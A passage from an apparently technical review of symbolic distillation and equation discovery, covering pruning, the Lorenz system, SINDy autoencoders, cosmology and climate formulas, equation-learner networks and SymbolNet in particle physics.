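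The notebook that accompanies the study, SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, also compares messages with the true forces. It calculates R² once with all the data and once without the worst 10% of points. Excluding those points shows whether a few extreme ones spoil an otherwise good fit, but it may hide errors in close encounters, where the forces are strongest.

### Does pruning find the number of dimensions?

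Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to match the bottleneck without knowing the number of dimensions in advance, and write that it discovers the best number automatically. SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* doesn't support this claim, because the user sets the final number of dimensions with `target_dim` before training begins. Pruning only selects which message dimensions to keep. In the particle experiment, it kept two.

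The demo shows that the chosen number need not be the smallest possible. It trains a network on noisy values of

y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄

The network is an MLP with 32 outputs, followed by a layer that can only compute a weighted sum of them. Pruning reduces the 32 outputs to 18, 11, 6, 4 and finally 2, with no overall increase in training error. One output would be enough, since the MLP could compute y itself, but the demo stops at two because that is its target number of outputs.

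The two surviving outputs are mixtures, as in the particle networks. The search returned

a = −9.18x₀² + (x₀ + 3.79) sin x₄

b = 9.05x₀² + 0.23x₀x₄ − 4.99 sin x₄

and, for the last layer, y = −0.104a + 0.178b − 0.003. Neither a nor b resembles the law. Substituting them into the last formula gives about 2.57x₀² − 1.28 sin x₄, plus small leftover terms, which is close to the law. Here a reader has to combine the formulas to see what the network computes.

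A researcher who doesn't know how many dimensions the messages need could shrink them until the error changes, as Cranmer and colleagues suggested in 2019. With pruning, this would mean continuing past the first acceptable size and watching for a jump in the error. For particles moving in two dimensions, the messages need at most two components, because the acceleration has two.

### Coordinates for a chaotic system

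The same problem arises outside graph networks whenever a network has to find its own variables. In the Lorenz experiment, which the first two sections introduced, Tan and colleagues hid a three-variable chaotic system inside ten measured quantities. The Lorenz equations are

ż₁ = σ(z₂ − z₁)

ż₂ = z₁(ρ − z₃) − z₂

ż₃ = z₁z₂ − βz₃

where a dot means the rate of change, and σ, ρ and β are constants. Multiplied out, they have seven terms. Tan and colleagues simulated 160,000 time steps, used the first half for training and the second for testing, and multiplied the three variables by a fixed random matrix to get ten.

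The network has an *encoder*, which converts the ten measurements into three internal variables h, an MLP that predicts how fast h changes, and a *decoder*, which converts the result back into ten rates of change. The encoder is linear, and the decoder has no weights of its own because the software calculates it from the encoder as a matrix inverse. The MLP is therefore the only nonlinear component and the only one that needs distilling.

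This design determines the internal variables only up to a change of coordinates. Suppose that h = Mz + c, for any invertible 3 × 3 matrix M and any shift c. If F stands for the Lorenz equations, then

ḣ = M F(M⁻¹(h − c))

is an equally accurate description of the system, and after decoding it gives the same predictions. The nine entries of M and the three of c are free. For most choices, each of the three equations turns into a full quadratic formula with ten terms, so seven simple terms become 30. Nothing in the training favours coordinates that keep the equations short. There is a small penalty, but it acts on the size of h and its rate of change.

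The formulas that PySR found are accordingly long. One of them is

ḣ₂ = h₁(−0.34h₂ − 4.46) − (h₂ + 0.53)(0.01h₃² − 16.31) + 8.72h₃

The coordinates explain only part of this. The Lorenz equations contain no products of more than two variables, and a linear change of coordinates cannot create any. This formula contains h₂h₃², a product of three, and so does the formula for ḣ₃ when multiplied out. Those terms must come from errors in the network or the search. They are small, and the formulas left about 0.2% of the variance in the rates of change unexplained on the test half of the trajectory, compared with 0.1% for the network.

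Tan and colleagues converted the formulas' trajectories back to the original coordinates and got the two-lobed shape typical of the Lorenz system. This shows that the formulas behave like the Lorenz system, but not that they recover its equations exactly.

### The SINDy autoencoder

An earlier method builds the preference for short equations into training. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019) combined an encoder and decoder with SINDy, the sparse regression method that picks a few terms from a fixed list. They also started from the Lorenz system, but disguised it more thoroughly by mixing the three variables and their cubes into 128 measurements. A linear encoder could still recover the three variables, but a linear decoder could not compute the cubes from them. The paper's encoder and decoder are both MLPs.

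The list contains every product of up to three of the internal variables, along with a constant, which makes 20 candidate terms for each equation and 60 coefficients in all. Training adjusts these coefficients together with the encoder and decoder, and the cost has four parts:

- the error in reconstructing the 128 measurements from the three variables
- the error in the predicted rates of change of the measurements
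- the error in the predicted rates of change of the three variables
- an L1 penalty on the coefficients

For the Lorenz system, the third part has a weight of zero. Every 500 passes through the data, the software permanently deletes any term whose coefficient is below 0.1 in size. Training ends with 1,000 passes without the L1 penalty, because the penalty makes the surviving coefficients slightly too small.

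The penalty on coefficients rewards the encoder for finding coordinates in which the equations have few terms. The best short model was

ż₁ = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂

ż₂ = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃

ż₃ = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂

It has seven terms, like the Lorenz equations, but some are different. Replacing z₂ with −0.917z₂ and z₃ with 0.524z₃ − 2.665 turns it into

ż₁ = −10.0z₁ + 10.0z₂

ż₂ = 27.7z₁ − 0.9z₂ − 5.5z₁z₃

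ż₃ = −2.7z₃ + 5.5z₁z₂

This is the Lorenz system with σ = 10.0, ρ = 27.7 and β = 2.7 (the true values are 10, 28 and 2.67). Measuring all three variables in units 5.5 times smaller turns both factors of 5.5 into 1. Two rescalings and a shift were enough to reach the Lorenz form without mixing the variables, whereas Tan and colleagues' internal variables can be any mixture of the true ones.

The result depended on the random starting weights. Of ten training runs on the same data, two produced models with seven terms, two with ten, one with 11, and five with 15 or more. All ten models left less than 1% of the variance unexplained, and those with ten terms had the lowest errors. Champion and colleagues preferred the fewest terms, so they chose the seven-term model with the lower error. In another test on simulated video of a swinging pendulum, five of ten runs found the correct equation.

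Tan and colleagues point out that, unlike the SINDy autoencoder, their method needs no list of candidate terms and can produce any kind of expression, which helps when the right terms are unknown. But the transformation that disguised the system in their test was linear, as were their encoder and decoder. This made the problem easier, yet they still did not obtain the short form of the equations. The comparison also doesn't show which search is better, because the SINDy autoencoder learns coordinates that suit the formula, while Tan and colleagues fixed the coordinates before the search began. In both methods the researcher must set the number of internal variables, which was three in each case.

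Both experiments also used simulated data without noise. Champion and colleagues list the need for nearly noise-free measurements as a limitation, since noise makes rates of change hard to estimate. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a network that separates noise from signal during training. On the Lorenz system, the method recovered readable equations and accurately estimated the noise that the researchers had added.

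## Formulas for cosmology and other fields where the law is unknown

In the force and Lorenz experiments, researchers could compare a distilled formula with the known law. In cosmology and climate science, often no short law is known, and one may not exist, so researchers have to test formulas in other ways.

### The density around dark matter halos

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Gravity pulls it into dense clumps called halos, where galaxies form. Cranmer and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts how dense a halo's surroundings are from the halos nearby. They measured this with the overdensity δ, which compares the density ρ in a region around the halo with the average density:

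δ = (ρ − average ρ) / average ρ

A halo with δ = 0 lies in a region of average density, and one with δ = 1 in a region twice as dense.

The data came from one simulation of the present-day universe, with 215,854 halos, each with a mass, a position and a velocity. Cranmer and colleagues connected all halos within 50 distance units of each other, at about 3 million light years per unit, which produced 30,437,218 directed edges. They report an average of 71 neighbours per halo, but there are 141 directed edges per halo, so they seem to have counted each pair once.

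They trained a graph network with 100 message numbers and the L1 penalty. Only one number stayed in use. Its standard deviation was about 0.01, while the other 99 were all below 0.00000001. The network was therefore predicting δ from a single sum over each halo's neighbours. The group ran the formula search on the edge function and the node function, combined the results and refitted the constants to the simulation data:

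δ = −0.156 + e / (3.80 + 0.0809 M)

e = Σ (0.438 + Mⱼ) / (7.06 + (15.5 dⱼ)^20.3)

M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ is the mass of neighbour j, and dⱼ is the distance to it. The group compared the distilled formula with one they designed by hand, which multiplies the total mass of all neighbours within 20 units by a factor that depends on M. They also distilled a version for data without masses, which uses each neighbour's speed relative to the halo instead.

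| Formula | Mean absolute error in δ |
|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 0.421 |
| Hand-designed, with masses | 0.121 |
| Distilled, with speeds | 0.120 |
| Distilled, with masses | 0.0882 |

The distilled formula has a 27% lower error than the hand-designed one. The version without masses matches the hand-designed formula. This could be useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that relative speed serves as a proxy for mass, since heavier halos accelerate nearby matter more.

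### How much of the formula is the smoothing window

Cranmer and colleagues explain the distance term by saying that closer halos should have more influence. But an exponent of 20.3 makes the influence almost a step function. The weight of a neighbour falls to half at a distance of 0.071, in the units of the fitted constants, and changes very quickly around that point:

| Distance, relative to the half-weight distance | Weight, relative to a neighbour at distance zero |
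|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 |

Neighbours inside this distance count almost equally and those outside it hardly count, so the formula is close to a sum over all halos within a fixed radius, like the hand-designed formula.

The radius also hardly depends on the version of the formula. The exponent is 13.2 in the version with speeds and 21.3 in a third version, fitted without the densest halos. The other constants differ too, but the half-weight distance is 0.071 in all three versions.

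Cranmer and colleagues don't state the units of these constants. The simulated box is 1,000 units wide, so the standard deviation of the positions along each axis is about 289 units. If the group divided positions by this number before fitting, as researchers commonly do, the half-weight distance is about 20.5 units. That is close to the hand-designed formula's smoothing radius of 20, which they probably also used to calculate δ.

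If so, much of the formula restates how the researchers defined the target and isn't a new law about how halos affect one another. The overdensity measures the matter inside a window, and the formula adds up the halos inside a window of the same size. The search still had to find the radius and the sharp edge from the data, whereas the hand-designed formula had the radius built in.

The rest is easier to see when the distance term is replaced by a sharp edge:

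δ ≈ −0.156 + 0.037 × (mass of neighbours + 0.438 × number of neighbours) / (1 + 0.021 M)

This formula has two other features that the definition of δ does not require. First, each neighbour adds a fixed amount as well as its mass, perhaps to represent matter outside the catalogued halos. Second, the halo's own mass lowers the prediction, whereas in the hand-designed formula it raises it. Cranmer and colleagues connect their formula to the known relationship between a halo's mass and its environment. Heavy halos cluster more strongly than matter in general, so dividing by a quantity that grows with mass could correct for this.

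These two features may explain why the formula is more accurate, but the group did not test them separately and left a detailed interpretation to a later study.

### Hiding the densest halos

Cranmer and colleagues also tested the formula on halos unlike those used to find it. They removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1, trained a new network on the rest and repeated the search. The search found a formula of the same form, and they fitted its constants to the same 80%.

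| | Error on the halos used for fitting | Error on the hidden halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate on the halos it was trained on, but its error more than doubled on the hidden ones. The formula's error rose by only 10%.

This shows that a distilled formula can extrapolate better than its network, but not that distilled formulas generally do. The target here is close to a sum of masses inside a window, which works the same way at high and low density, so a formula of this form should extrapolate well. A short formula with the wrong form can fail badly outside the data it was fitted to, as 0.975x did in the sine example.

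The test also used a single cut on a single simulation, so the hidden halos have the same physics and cosmological parameters as the others. The group reports one network, and a network trained from another random start might have done better or worse than 0.142. They also give no error for the hand-designed formula on the hidden halos, so it might have extrapolated just as well.

### The matter density of the universe

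Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) tested their formulas much more widely in *A universal equation to predict Ωₘ from halo and galaxy catalogues*. They trained a graph network to estimate Ωₘ, the share of the universe's energy density that consists of matter, from the positions and speeds of halos in simulations with Ωₘ between 0.1 and 0.5.

The network chosen for distillation was smaller than an earlier one, which had a mean relative error of 5.6%. It passes messages only once and uses two numbers per message and two per halo, which raised the error to about 6.4%. Replacing it with five formulas (two for the messages, two for the halos and one for the final estimate) raised the error to 6.7%. Always guessing 0.3 would give an error of about 44%.

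One of the message formulas is

message = |1.62 (vᵢ − vⱼ) + 0.45| + 1.98 (vᵢ − vⱼ) + 0.55

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the rescaled speeds of two nearby halos. The message rises ten times as steeply with the speed difference when halo i is faster than when it is much slower. The form of this formula is partly the researchers' own work. PySR had returned formulas with arbitrary mixtures of the two speeds, and the group rewrote them to use only the difference. This also made them more accurate.

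Shao and colleagues trained on simulations from one program, Gadget. They tested the formulas on halos from five other programs that calculate gravity in different ways, and from programs that also simulate gas and stars. The errors were similar throughout.

Galaxies were harder. The network was inaccurate on galaxy catalogues, and so were the formulas until the group adjusted one constant, the scale that converts speeds in kilometres per second to v. They fitted a separate value for each set of simulations:

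| Simulations | Speed scale (km/s) | Error, all catalogues | Error, catalogues of 1,000 to 6,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 126.5 | 15.35% | 9.76% |
| IllustrisTNG | 99.6 | 12.85% | 10.34% |
| Magneticum | 147.2 | 6.89% | 7.02% |
| SB28 | 100.0 | 16.17% | 12.24% |
| SIMBA | 122.5 | 8.50% | 8.29% |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | 114.5 | 4.08% | 4.08% |

The errors are low for formulas that the group had derived from halos alone, but the adjustment used the known values of Ωₘ in each set of simulations. The adjustment also makes the comparison with the network unfair, because the researchers did not adjust the network. Nobody knows which scale is right for the real universe, and the researchers leave how to choose it to future work. The result for SWIFT-EAGLE, the best in the table, is a weak test because all of those simulations have Ωₘ = 0.3, so the fit only had to match a single number.

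The last column shows another limit. The training catalogues contained between 1,000 and 6,000 halos, and the formulas often gave values that were too low for smaller catalogues and too high for larger ones. The final formula sums a quantity over every halo in the catalogue and multiplies the total by a fixed constant, so a catalogue of the same universe covering twice the volume would give a different Ωₘ.

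Shao and colleagues speculate that the formulas reflect a fundamental relation between matter density and the motion of halos. They interpret only the message formulas, because the halo formulas are more complex. "Universal" in the title is too strong, because they did not apply the formulas to a real galaxy survey and the formulas needed a new constant for each set of simulated galaxies.

### Cloud cover in a climate model

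Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells usually 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Clouds are often smaller than this, so the model estimates the cloud-covered share of each cell from averages such as its humidity. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) searched for a better formula for this estimate. They used simulations with cells about 2.5 kilometres wide and averaged the results over cells about 80 kilometres wide.

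They trained small networks to find the most useful of 24 candidate inputs, adding one input at a time. They gave the top five to PySR: relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and how fast humidity changes with height. PySR fitted formulas to the simulation data rather than to a network's outputs, so the result is not a distilled formula, although *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) describes it as one.

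The chosen formula has 11 adjustable constants and an R² of 0.94. A network with the same five inputs reached 0.962. One part of the formula depends on cloud water w and cloud ice i, in milligrams per kilogram of air:

−1 / (w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

With no water or ice, this term lowers the estimated cloud cover by 94 percentage points. A milligram of ice has the same effect as 3.8 milligrams of water. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) notes that this difference appears in several models and suggests that such unexpected but consistent features could lead to discoveries.

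Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, then put the formula into ICON, a global climate model. At first, the model's radiation was far from satellite observations. The group had to readjust 24 of the model's constants, including ten in the formula, by running hundreds of short simulations and a few dozen longer ones. The formula's constant term ended at 0.118, down from 0.4435 in the 2023 fit, so the formula's form carried over better than its constants.

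The original model received the same automatic adjustment, which makes the comparison fair. Over 20 simulated years, the new formula reduced the error in cloud cover from 11.66% to 9.87%. The improvement was largest over the Southern Ocean, where the error fell by 76%. Cloud cover over Canada and Greenland, which was already too high, increased further. The error in sunlight reflected to space fell by only 0.11 watts per square metre.

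The scientists who found the formula have therefore used it in a working climate model, but the wider field has not yet adopted it.

### Ocean mixing and dusty plasma

*A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* describes a case of actual distillation, in which Sane and colleagues (2025) started from a network that estimates how strongly the ocean mixes at each depth and used equation discovery and empirical fitting to turn its results into formulas. The framework also adds a module to MOM6, a widely used ocean model, that runs trained networks directly, so modellers no longer need to distil a network into a formula to use what it has learned.

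In the dusty plasma experiments described earlier, the known formula that Yu and colleagues fitted to their network's output was

force = (A / ρ) · (1/ρ + 1/λ) · e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the horizontal distance between two particles, λ is the screening length, and A depends on the particles' charges. The formula fits well but has a systematic error, which the researchers expected because the formula leaves out the wakes of ions beneath the particles. The network did not have to follow the formula, so comparing the two showed where the formula falls short. Fitting the formula directly to the measured particle tracks would have mixed this error with the other forces on the particles.

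In another dusty plasma study, *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026), other researchers cite this work, but the citation doesn't show that anyone else uses the fitted forces.

### Testing a formula without a known law

**New simulators.** Testing a formula on data from other programs, as Shao and colleagues did, can show whether it depends on the quirks of one program, but not whether the programs share errors. The six programs that simulate only gravity solve the same physical problem by different numerical methods, so agreement between them is weak evidence about the real universe. The programs that add gas and stars also differ in their physics, which makes them a harder test.

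To test whether results hold in new regimes, researchers can hold back a type of data as well as a random sample. *Maximum updraft velocity beyond CAPE* (2026), a study of how fast air rises in storms, did this before searching for a formula. It used neural networks to identify inputs that predict well across different storm regimes, then limited the search to those inputs. A search over all the inputs might have found relationships that hold only in the training simulations.

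Grundner and colleagues tested their cloud formula on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a model with observations. Without adjustment, every method they tried did badly (R² below 0.15). They then refitted each method's constants to a single column of air at a single moment. The formula's mean squared error fell to 148, against 200 for the best networks. With much more data the networks were more accurate again, so the formula's advantage was that it needed little new data.

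There are no observations of a future climate, so Grundner and colleagues raised the sea surface temperature by 4 °C in their model and compared the changes with theory and other models. As expected, high clouds rose, low clouds became rarer at low and middle latitudes, and total cloud cover fell by 1.65%. But a formula could pass this test by sharing the errors of other models.

**Physical limits.** It is much easier to work out what a formula predicts in extreme conditions than what a network predicts. Grundner and colleagues listed seven requirements for cloud cover, including that it must lie between 0 and 100% and must not fall when humidity rises. Their formula broke the humidity rule in dry air, where lower humidity gave more cloud. They fixed this by setting a minimum humidity, about 32% at average temperature, below which the formula's result no longer changes. The fix affected about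 1% of the data and did not reduce the formula's accuracy. The formula is still flawed in extremely hot air, where it predicts complete cloud cover if humidity is above about 60% and none if it is lower.

The dark matter formula also has limits that make no physical sense. Its prediction cannot fall below −0.156, although an empty region has an overdensity of −1. As a halo's own mass grows, the prediction falls towards −0.156 no matter how many neighbours the halo has. The formula is therefore usable only for halos and surroundings similar to those in the simulation.

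A physical limit can also test the network before anyone fits a formula. Theory predicts that two dust particles at the same height push each other equally hard. Yu and colleagues' network learned forces that obeyed this rule, although they had not built it in.

To keep units consistent, *Neural Infalling Cloud Equations (NICE)* (2024), which models gas clouds in space, used PySR's check on physical units during the search. Grundner and colleagues instead searched with rescaled inputs that had no units, then converted the constants back. One of these constants is a length of 585 metres, which is multiplied by the change in humidity per metre to give the required unitless number.

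A units check can rule out a formula but not confirm it, because many wrong formulas have consistent units. A formula's constants also need units to be used on new data. Without them, a cosmologist applying the dark matter formula to a different simulation would have to guess how to convert distances.

*Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation* (2026) fits rainfall formulas directly to data and runs each search with three random seeds. It favours forms that appear more than once because these are less likely to be chance results of the search. However, all three runs use data from the same source, so a recurring form could still reflect a bias in those data.

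## Networks built from symbolic units

In most of the work described so far, researchers trained a network and then searched for a formula that imitates it, which adds a second approximation to the first. The alternative is to build the network out of mathematical operations, so that anyone can write down its formula from its weights. Strictly speaking, this is symbolic regression by gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, not symbolic distillation. The hard part is then the training, which has to remove nearly all the connections before the formula is short enough to read.

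### The equation learner

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, introduced a network of this kind, the equation learner. It differs from an MLP in its nonlinear functions. An MLP normally uses the same one throughout, but a layer of the equation learner passes its weighted sums to several kinds of unit:

- identity units, which pass a sum on unchanged
- sine and cosine units
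- sigmoid units, which apply the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)
- multiplication units, which take two sums and multiply them

The last layer computes only weighted sums. Addition needs no unit of its own, because every layer starts with sums.

Each multiplication unit takes only two factors, so the depth of the network limits the degree of the formula. One hidden layer can multiply two variables together, and two hidden layers can multiply up to four. Martius and Lampert left out division, logarithms and roots because these are undefined for some inputs.

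### Training in three phases

A newly initialised network uses all its units, and its formula would fill pages. To get rid of most of the terms, Martius and Lampert minimise

average squared error + λ Σ|w|

where the second part is an L1 penalty on the weights w, and λ sets its strength. Applying the penalty from the start causes trouble, because it pulls every weight towards zero at a constant rate, while the pull from the data is weak wherever the neighbouring weights are small. Many weights reach zero and stay there, even if they should have ended up with the opposite sign. The penalty also makes the surviving weights too small. Martius and Lampert therefore change it during training:

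1. For the first quarter of training, λ is zero and the weights move freely.
2. From then until 95% of the way through, the penalty is on, and many weights shrink to almost nothing.
3. For the last 5%, λ is zero again. The software fixes every weight smaller than 0.001 at zero, and the others settle at the values that fit the data best.

### Reading a formula off the weights

A pendulum with angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂ obeys ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −9.81 sin x₁. Martius and Lampert divided both equations by 9.81 to give the two outputs a similar scale, and trained the network on 1,000 noisy points with x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2. These invented weights multiply out to the formulas they published:

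| Unit | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Weight to y₁ | Weight to y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0.50 | 0.206 | 0 |
| Sine | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The identity unit outputs 0.50x₂, and y₁ is 0.206 times that, or 0.103x₂. The sine unit gives y₂ = sin(−x₁). Multiplying both by 9.81 gives ẋ₁ = 1.01x₂ and ẋ₂ = −9.81 sin x₁, which is the pendulum's law with a 1% error in one constant.

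Inside the training range, the equation learner and an MLP both had errors close to the noise level of 0.01. On points up to twice as far out, the equation learner's error was 0.016 and the MLP's was 0.364. On simulated robot arms with three to five joints, the equation learner's extrapolation errors were between 0.018 and 0.036, and the MLP's were between 0.35 and 0.42.

### Choosing among trained networks

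Training with different values of λ, depths and numbers of units produces different formulas. Held-out data from the training range cannot show which is right, because different formulas can be almost equal there, as cos x and 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 are when x is small. Martius and Lampert rank the networks separately by error on held-out data and by number of active units, then pick the one with the lowest sum of squared ranks. A network that is third on error and second on simplicity scores 9 + 4 = 13, so it beats one that is first on error and fifth on simplicity, which scores 1 + 25 = 26.

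This rule can choose the wrong formula. One of their test functions contains x₂ cos θ, where θ depends on x₁, and representing the product exactly takes two hidden layers and at least six active units. The rule chose a network with one hidden layer and five active units, which had replaced the product with two waves whose phases shift with x₂. Such a replacement is possible because

sin(θ + c) − sin(θ − c) = 2 sin c · cos θ

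and sin c is close to c when c is small. Martius and Lampert describe the approximation as good for x₂ between −2 and 2. Their test points went no further than that, so the low test error did not reveal that the form was wrong.

Training can also get stuck. On a function containing (1 + x₂) sin(πx₁), nine runs out of ten ended in a poor solution that failed outside the training range. The network's cosine units were redundant, because a cosine is a shifted sine and every weighted sum can include a constant, and they gave training more ways to go wrong. After Martius and Lampert removed them, the network found the correct formula every time.

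### Division

Many physical laws contain a fraction, including those for a pendulum hanging from a moving cart, where the 2016 network extrapolated no better than an MLP. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division. The trouble with a/b is that both its value and its slope grow without limit as b approaches zero, so a single training step near that point can throw the weights far off. They took several precautions:

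- Division units appear only in the output layer.
- A unit returns a/b when b is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.
- The threshold starts at 1 and falls as 1/√(t + 1), where t counts passes through the data, so it is 0.1 after 99 passes.
- A penalty of θ − b applies whenever b is below θ.
- On every 50th pass, the network runs on random inputs from the wider range where the formula will be used. These inputs have no measured outputs. Training only penalises denominators below the threshold and outputs larger than 10 in size.

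Allowing only positive denominators is a minor restriction, because a/b equals (−a)/(−b), and Sahoo and colleagues argue that measured quantities never fall exactly where a law diverges. The unit still cannot represent a law whose denominator changes sign within the data.

Sahoo and colleagues also replaced the ranking rule, which they had found unreliable on complicated formulas because it gives different ranks to networks with practically the same error. The new rule rescales the error and the number of units to lie between 0 and 1 and adds their squares. A second version uses 40 measurements from outside the training range. With those measurements, they got better results when they ignored the number of units.

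The network recovered sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1) in all ten runs, while Eureqa missed it in four of five cases. The table shows the median error outside the training range on three harder functions, without the 40 extra points.

| Function contains | 2018 network | 2016 network | MLP | Eureqa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| (1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
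| cos(2x₂ sin(πx₁)) | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Eureqa was just as good on the first two. On the third, both programs found the right formula in about half of the runs once they had the 40 points.

Sahoo and colleagues also tested the network on eight random formulas. It failed to identify most of them without the extra points, and failed on two even with the points. The test was favourable because they had generated the formulas with the network's own architecture, so the network could represent every one.

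On the cart and pendulum, the network with symbolic units had a median error of 0.06 outside the training range, compared with 0.18 for the MLP and 0.19 for Eureqa. One of its ten runs had an error of 4.20, whereas always predicting zero would have given 0.96.

They then used the learned equations to control a simulated cart, which had to swing its pole from hanging to upright and keep it there. The data came from 20-second runs with random pushes, in which the pole mostly stayed near the bottom. At each step the controller simulated 1,000 random sequences of pushes with the learned equations and applied the first push of the best one. Two runs of data, one for training and one for choosing the network, were enough in most experiments. With an MLP in place of the equations, the controller swung the pole around but did not come close to balancing it.

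### Training a formula inside a larger network

Gradients can pass through an equation learner, so it can be trained together with other networks. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, did this with pairs of handwritten digits. An encoder network turned each image into a single number z, and an equation learner predicted the digits' sum from the two numbers. The training data included the sums but no labels for the individual digits.

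The encoder learned a scale of its own, on which the digit is about 4.519 − 1.788z. Adding two digits on this scale should give 9.04 − 1.788z₁ − 1.788z₂, and the equation learner's formula was

sum = 9 − 1.809z₁ − 1.802z₂

Readers can recognise this as addition only if they know how z relates to the digits. Kim and colleagues also trained the system only on pairs with sums below 15 and tested it on new images with larger sums. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 0.6% when an ordinary ReLU network replaced the equation learner.

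In another experiment, the encoder compressed observations of an oscillator into a single number, z. This number was close to a linear function of the squared frequency, ω², rather than of ω, with the fitted relation ω² = 0.464 − 0.927z. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, since the equations of motion contain ω² and a network given ω would need an extra squaring unit. Training the formula and the encoder together therefore favours variables that keep the formula short, as it does in the SINDy autoencoder.

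Kim and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the square root of each weight's absolute value. A weight of 0.01 then adds 0.1 to the penalty instead of 0.01, so training pushes small weights toward zero much harder. They also tried penalizing the number of nonzero weights, using random gates to make this penalty trainable. The table shows how often each version found the right formula in 20 runs.

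| Target | Square-root penalty | Penalty on the number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 60% | 75% |
| x³ | 30% | 5% |
| xy | 80% | 100% |
| xy/2 + z/2 | 5% | 95% |
| exp(−x²) | 5% | 15% |
| x² + sin(2πy) | 20% | 80% |

The failures are striking because these formulas are very short. Kim and colleagues reply that one success is enough, because the wrong formulas have errors many times larger outside the training range and are easy to reject. But at a 5% success rate, a researcher needs about 59 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and rejecting the wrong formulas requires data from outside the training range.

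### SymbolNet

Equation learners had mostly been tried on problems with a handful of inputs. *SymbolNet* (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2024) aimed at problems with hundreds or thousands. The goal was speed rather than understanding, because experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have to process data in less than a microsecond on special chips, and a short formula uses far fewer of a chip's resources than a network does.

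SymbolNet prunes within a single phase of training. Each weight w has a trainable threshold t and is treated as zero while |w| is below t. A pruned weight can return if it grows past its threshold again. Inputs and operators also have thresholds. A pruned sine becomes the identity, and a pruned multiplication becomes an addition. A penalty pushes the thresholds up and fades out as the share of pruned parts approaches the user's target.

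One test was to identify which of five particles had produced a jet, a spray of particles in the detector, from 16 measured features. A set of five formulas with an average complexity of 16 was right 71% of the time, and an ordinary network with thousands of weights reached 75%. The formula for the Z boson is

score = 0.43 exp(−6.9c²)

where c is one of the 16 features. At equal complexity, SymbolNet was more accurate than an equation learner trained in phases and about as accurate as PySR.

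For handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs, SymbolNet produced a formula for each of the ten digits. At an average complexity of 90, the formulas were right 80% of the time, and at about 300, they were right 90% of the time. The formula for the digit 2, one of the shorter ones, is the sine of a weighted sum of 17 pixels, which does not help anyone see why an image shows a 2.

Pruning can also remove the wrong parts. In *PruneSymNet*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) pruned a symbolic network step by step, each time keeping the connection with the lowest error. They found that this often misses the best formula, so their method keeps several candidates and chooses among them at the end.

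### An independent test in particle physics

Bahl, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression*, compared SymbolNet with PySR while looking for ways to detect a violation of CP symmetry, under which physics stays the same when one swaps particles with antiparticles and mirrors space. If the Higgs boson respects this symmetry, a quantity that changes sign under the operation should be positive as often as negative, so an imbalance would be clear evidence of a violation. The form of the answer matters because this test works only if the quantity changes sign exactly.

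They trained both programs on simulated collisions to tell a positive violation from a negative one of the same size. The formula from PySR has the form

1.86 sin Δφ / (|…| + 0.60)

where Δφ is an angle between two jets, and the dots stand for an expression that the symmetry leaves unchanged. The whole formula therefore changes sign with Δφ. One SymbolNet run gave a formula with the same property. Another run with the same settings gave a formula without it, which separated the samples better but could not serve as clear evidence. The researchers noticed this by reading the formula, which they could not have done with an ordinary classifier.

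The next table shows how many standard deviations would separate a strong violation from no violation, for programs trained on either a strong violation or one a tenth as large. A formula that physicists already used gives a separation of 6.76 standard deviations.

| Method | Trained on strong violation | Trained on weak violation |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 6.98 | 7.07 |
| SymbolNet | 7.07 | 1.67 |
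| Decision trees | 6.71 | 3.27 |

SymbolNet also needed about ten times as many simulated collisions as PySR to reach its best performance. A penalty for breaking the symmetry hardly affected PySR, which builds formulas up from simple ones, but it seriously harmed SymbolNet. SymbolNet starts from a complicated formula that breaks the symmetry, so the penalty caused training to switch off useful parts early on.

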